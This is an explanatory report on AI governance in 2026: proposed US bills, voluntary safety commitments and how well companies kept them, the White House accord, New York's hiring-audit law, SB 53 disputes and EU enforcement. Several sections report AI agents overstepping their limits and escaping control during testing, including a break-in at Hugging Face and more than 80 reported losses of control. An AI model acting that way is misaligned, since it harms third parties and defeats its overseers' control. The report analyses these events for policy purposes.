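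President Trump opposes federal legislation. Duball reports that he thinks frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, that developers already police themselves well, and that agencies such as the FBI can catch people who misuse AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, his administration also wants to keep the country ahead of China and sees burdensome regulation as an obstacle. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, the White House announced a voluntary accord with six companies.

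The complexity of AI models is a fair reason to worry about badly written rules, but it also makes a company's own assurances harder to trust, and government testers have already produced useful results on complex models. Law enforcement is better suited to misuse, where the FBI can arrest a fraudster, than to unintended harm such as the Hugging Face break-in, which no human hacker had planned. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that liability and regulation are needed because AI developers make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences.

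The government already influences model releases without a statute. In summer 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it broadly after the administration approved the wider release. The Center for American Progress sees this as government approval in practice. A licensing law would at least specify the test developers had to pass and give them a way to appeal, which an informal request need not do.

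By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
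| **Main condition** | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with sponsors from both parties. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. By then, developers may have replaced today's models several times.

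Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

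## What have AI companies promised voluntarily, and have they kept it?

Leading AI companies have made several rounds of public safety promises since 2023. They have mostly kept the most visible ones, such as publishing a safety framework, though sometimes late. There is much less public evidence that they protect their models from theft or share what they know with governments. Some have rewritten promises that were about to constrain them. Six companies made the most detailed recent set of promises at the White House in September 2026, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December.

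### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later.

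| | White House, 2023 | G7 code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who made the promise** | 16 companies, most of them American | Governments wrote the code and invited developers to follow it | 20 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates |
| **What it contains** | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | 11 actions, including risk management and public reporting | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's own limits |
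| **Who checks** | Nobody | Developers can answer an OECD questionnaire, but the OECD does not verify the answers | Nobody, though companies promised to report publicly |

The companies promised the White House that they would test models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

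The scope of the promises was not always clear. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The September wording would therefore have covered a small developer's improved model that still trailed GPT-4, but the July wording would not.

### How 16 companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The researchers looked for public evidence on each indicator from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

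A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so companies could raise their scores by publishing more. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had the six highest scores.

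Some indicators were much easier to satisfy than others:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Says what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for all the risks named in the promise | 2 |
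| Gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that took little extra effort, such as describing what their models can do, which they have to do anyway to sell them. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. But the researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

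Companies averaged just 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven of them got no points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Companies also scored poorly on their promise to reward people who report flaws, averaging 34%.

### What the scores can and cannot prove

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because details could help an attacker. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is clearly possible.

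A point does not prove that a company kept its promise in full. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. They also gave companies that make no sound or image models full marks for labelling such content. This helped Cohere, which got 13 of the 30 points (43%) but would have scored 35% without the four labelling indicators.

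Vague promises also made the scoring less reliable. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, compared with about 50% if each had awarded points at random in about half of the cases. A small gap between two companies therefore means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for differences in interpretation to explain.

The study cannot show what companies would have done without the promises, because nobody scored them on the same indicators before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, these companies were already doing some of what they promised. It would have been better to score all the companies before July 2023 and compare their progress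 with that of developers that did not sign, such as Mistral and xAI.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be precise, so that everyone knows the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Promises should also be targeted, because it makes little sense to ask a company that trains no models to protect model weights. The public should also be able to verify them. For example, six months after signing, companies could publish a report listing what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it.

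### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul commitments met part of this standard because they included a deadline and a document that anyone could look for. METR, an independent evaluator, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by then, so at least 60% had kept their most visible promise. That is a better record than many of the White House promises have.

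The frameworks were often weak. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published an assessment of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved considerably by copying competitors. Because the criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, a low score is stronger evidence that a framework was weak than that a company broke its promise.

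The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view that month. Its expert panel graded eight developers on their safety practices and gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep highly capable future systems under control. The grades depend on the panel's judgement, and the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it publishes the evidence behind them.

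In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. Rost includes them because they are what governs the most capable models in practice. That is less true now that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, though developers can still rewrite those frameworks.

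### Promises kept, delayed and rewritten

Companies have sometimes kept promises even when doing so took time or money. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it switched on the stronger safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent that July. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company assessed the risks itself, so outsiders could see that it had acted but not whether it had acted early enough.

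Companies kept other promises late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, a new flagship model, without a public safety report.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, only three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. Companies promised public transparency in Seoul, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing a report after a release and do not define whether an experimental version counts as a release. A deadline counted from the first day of public access would have resolved both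 points.

Companies have also changed what they promised. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The clause is understandable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if others don't share it, but it also means that a less careful competitor can lead OpenAI to lower its own standards.

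Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it made a larger change, dropping the commitment in its original 2023 framework to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular risk reports.

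A company should be able to correct a framework that turns out to be wrong, and few people knew in 2023 what a good one would look like. A company that changes a rule when no model is close to breaking it may have learned something, but if it makes the change days before a release that would otherwise break the rule, the promise has done little to limit its behaviour. Readers can tell which happened only if the company keeps its old versions online and dates every change.

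A company can also fail to keep a promise without publicly changing its wording. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to empower its trust and safety teams, one of the five indicators for which Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence. OpenAI still had the highest total score of the 16 companies, so publishing a lot about safety does not guarantee safe testing.

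### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of such break-ins, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new agreement. Its official title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not limited to future AI that surpasses people.

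Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord and circulated the draft. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 promises.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

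- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **An independent board committee** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

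The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. For example, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and all six companies or their predecessors could already hire outside testers. As with the 2023 promises, it will be hard to tell how much the accord changes.

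The original text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Promise | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is, and whether it can stop a release |
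| **31 December 2026** | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the work must finish |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the minimum is |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the meeting is late or finds a failure |

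None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would meet them.

### Is the accord precise, targeted and verifiable?

The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 promises, most of which had no deadline, but its substance is vague. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, give it one model to examine for a week, and meet the deadline. The promise about the board is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails has not broken the promise.

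Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can report that a company follows its internal standards even if those standards are low. The companies' regular meetings could produce a common minimum, but the accord sets no date for one.

The accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises, which applied the same text to model developers, a chip designer and companies that mainly build products on other companies' models. Most of the six signatories are frontier developers, and the four layers suit companies that train and run their own models. They suit Nvidia less well because it mainly sells chips, although it also trains models. A promise aimed at Nvidia might instead cover how it checks who buys large numbers of its chips. Microsoft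 and Amazon are not part of the accord, even though both develop advanced models.

The accord also focuses on dangerous abilities and on models that go beyond their limits. It would have applied directly to the Hugging Face break-in, but a company could pass every check it lists without testing whether its models flatter users or respond badly to people in crisis.

Outsiders will find it hardest to judge whether the companies have kept their word. The public can see whether a company names an auditor and announces a roadmap. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four points requires the company to publish the findings. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, also asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because a company could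 satisfy the accord with an inexperienced auditor.

The text could be changed slightly so that each company promises to publish, by 30 June 2027, its auditor's name, the systems the auditor examined, the access it had and its main findings, with any redactions marked. The auditor could then withhold details that would help an attacker, and readers would still know what it had checked. In February 2027, a researcher could score the six companies on the five dated promises, much as Wang and colleagues did. This would take just 30 judgements, but it would work only if the companies provided evidence of the steps they take in private.

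Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called the accord only "a start". It puts more layers of internal checking in place at each company than the 2023 promises did, and a good internal team with real authority might have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But a company that ignored its own staff's warnings could also ignore a new team, and the public might not find out.

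### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak. A company could at least demonstrate a shutdown mechanism to an outside tester by stopping a group of agents mid-task and timing how long it takes.

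The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are much more general. They came out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. Constantin (2026) summarises the ten principles in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They say that AI should serve people and the environment, that people must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that developers should make AI safe, honest and transparent by design. They also call for caution in developing frontier AI, a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work and wider access to education.

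The principles are neither precise nor targeted by the standards that Wang and colleagues set out. They do not specify how much caution is enough, and they address governments as well as companies. Nobody could verify whether a company had complied, because almost any company could claim that it already did. However, judging them as failed regulation would be unfair. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as values and limits that can guide decisions, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

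It is unclear whether companies have promised to follow the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement says only that participants from these companies and others contributed to the principles. A list of signatories would be useful, because a company that helped write the text can later say it never agreed to be bound by it. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now have to put them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

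## What happens once AI rules are binding?

If nobody checks, a company can ignore a law much as it can ignore a voluntary commitment. The longest compliance record for an AI rule comes from a New York City law on hiring software, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Researchers found few signs of compliance but could not tell how many employers had broken the law. The laws on frontier AI are newer. By early December 2026, they had led to accusations and official questions, but no public ruling that a developer had broken them.

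### Looking for New York's missing audits

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The resulting study, *Null Compliance* (2024), covered 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

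According to the study, nobody can conclude that 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to tell anyone. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software or give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply.

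The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to. When the researchers asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. That could explain some of the missing notices, but not the missing audits, which employers must post publicly. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

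The audits that did appear showed few signs of possible discrimination. Auditors compare groups using an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8.

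Some employers may have chosen not to publish worse results. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can keep using its tool, but publishing that result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuous violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

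The law changed at least one employer's behaviour. The employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether it treated its New York applicants more fairly as a result, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC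 Promises Improvements*, add that someone told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The 17 are the staff's judgements, and no court or agency has ruled on them. The department chose the 32 from lists of companies known to have posted audits, so its review could not have identified employers that had posted nothing.

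The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt say the law allows such proactive enforcement, but *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

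The department has become more ambitious since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, a larger budget and a new data analysis division. The firm expects closer scrutiny of AI in general and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. If every large employer gave the city such a list, it would have the denominator the students lacked.

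### Complying with as few words as possible

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares some of the first responses. OpenAI's summary is vague, though the company says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item the law lists. According to the paper, none of the summaries is specific enough to guarantee that anyone's copyright or personal data is protected.

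These developers could hardly claim that the law did not cover them, so they all published something, though what they published may not be good enough. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, for which the European Commission has issued a template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found no earlier research on how to judge such summaries and proposes a method. Without an agreed standard, a regulator will struggle to penalise a company for a summary that is short but not false.

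### Did OpenAI break its own safety framework?

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the accusation and OpenAI's response.

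In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promises to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the company is supposed to place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

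OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. It did publish assessments of these models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger highlighted by the Hugging Face break-in.

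OpenAI's published safety reports don't include the tiers. By early December, no court had ruled on whether the omission broke the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about what it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it departed from its own plan. The state could find out by asking for the scores and the dates on which staff recorded them.

The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under the law. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had made a specific promise.

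### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its heading, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger and pay civil penalties.

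The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court had ruled on the state's allegations by early December.

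The suit tests how far existing law reaches. State officials had said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, but a company can break consumer protection law by misleading people about safety, even if no one is injured. The deception claim therefore depends on fairly ordinary evidence, such as what OpenAI said and what its managers knew.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict and can take years. California courts held three companies liable for lead paint in people's homes, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Two years later, a California judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers.

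### What the EU has asked so far

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

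The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and went particularly to companies that had skipped informal talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data. Unlike New York's regulator, the office thus started with companies that had been silent.

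After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems that summer, the Commission began to mention its stronger powers in public. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

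Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. The Commission could argue that a developer with models already on sale must also manage the risks of its next versions. If the exemption does apply, the EU may have little power over this kind of incident, however large its fines.

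By early December, the publicly known steps were questions to companies, which do not establish that any company broke the law. The questions may still lead companies to improve their records, since the AI Office can fine them for a misleading answer.

### How Italy changed ChatGPT

The clearest case of enforcement changing an AI product came under a data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It saw no legal basis for using the data to train ChatGPT and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, and the authority published conditions for lifting the order.

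ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice and a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data. Italian users also had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. The changes matched the authority's list and took less than a month, so its demands almost certainly caused them. But the changes were modest. A child under 13 could get past the age question by clicking a button, and the form could not remove what the model had already learned.

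OpenAI acted on the order quickly because it could not serve Italy until it did. The AI Office can now restrict a general-purpose model in the same way.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT to measure its effects on programmers. In their first study, of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe, the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also started using tools that get around blocks. A later study of more than 36,000 programmers found that without ChatGPT, experienced Italians did less routine work, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Neither study suggests that the four-week ban did lasting damage to programmers' output, though a permanent ban could well do more harm.

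### What the GDPR did to apps

Better evidence on the downsides of regulation comes from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

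Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new apps matters more. Developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many launch, some of the missing ones would have become popular. The researchers modeled the market to estimate this loss and concluded that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

That estimate does not include the value of better privacy, so it cannot show whether the law did more good than harm. The long-run figure also depends on the model's assumptions. Because the law applied to almost the whole store at once, its effects are harder to separate from those of other changes in the same period.

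The result only partly applies to AI rules. The GDPR covers nearly any app that handles Europeans' personal data, including one built by a student. SB 53's main duties fall on large developers, few of which would close because of the cost of publishing a safety framework. The AI Act's high-risk duties are more like the GDPR, because they also cover small companies that sell software for screening job applicants or grading pupils. Some of these companies may drop such products or never start making them. The duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure how many will.

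### Estimates for the AI Act, and who can afford it

Only forecasts exist for the AI Act. The Commission published its own in 2021, supported by a study, much of it by the Brussels think tank CEPS. The figures are based on an assumed development cost of about €170,000 for a high-risk system.

| Expense | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| **Meeting the requirements for one system** | €6,000 to €7,000 |
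| **Checking that the system meets them** | €3,000 to €7,500 |
| **Setting up a quality management system from scratch** | €193,000 to €330,000 |
| **Maintaining the quality management system** | €71,400 a year |

The first two items come to between 5% and 9% of the development cost. The quality management system, a set of documented procedures for the whole company, costs more than the product. Many medical device makers already have one, but a new software company probably doesn't.

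The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated its total cost at €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the official study replied that this estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely, since they expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The official figures look more credible for a single product, but they are also guesses about a draft law, made before ChatGPT and the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

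Fixed costs favour large companies. If a company spends *F* on procedures and *v* on each of its *n* customers, its cost per customer is

*F*/*n* + *v*

Suppose *F* is €193,000. A start-up that sells a hiring tool to 50 employers has to recover €3,860 from each of them, while a rival with 5,000 customers has to recover about €39 from each. The AI Act reduces this gap a little by letting the smallest companies use simpler procedures.

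The GDPR helped some large companies, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

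AI rules could have a similar effect when customers choose between suppliers. A hospital worried about liability may prefer a famous company's product to a better one from a company it has never heard of. A revenue threshold like SB 53's works the other way, because it places the heaviest duties on the companies best able to pay for them, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most of those duties.

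### Where free speech limits AI rules

American courts can strike down laws that restrict speech, and they have struck down one on deepfakes. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which banned people from knowingly spreading certain deceptive AI-made content about elections. The law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the label's text had to be as large as the largest text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill the whole screen.

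John Mendez, a federal judge in California, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. A law that targets speech because of its content has to serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little speech as possible. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could harm elections but found the ban far too broad, partly because people can answer a false video with more speech and can already sue for defamation. He also struck down a second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to deal with such videos. He based that decision on a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and did not rule on free speech.

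A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning applies best to laws about political messages. Bans on sexual deepfakes have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. The highest courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, though a court could treat fake images differently. Rules that keep an AI agent out of other people's computers restrict conduct much more than speech.

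It is harder to predict how courts will treat disclosure laws. In September 2024, a federal appeals court sided with X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require plain facts about a product, such as a warning on a medicine. A duty to publish test results looks like a requirement to state facts, whereas a duty to explain which social harms a model might cause is closer to a requirement to express opinions.

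Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued over AB 2013, arguing among other things that requiring it to describe its training data is compelled speech. Legislators can reduce the risk of such challenges by asking for specific facts, which would also make it harder for a company to comply by submitting a vague paragraph.

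## What does self-regulation in other industries show?

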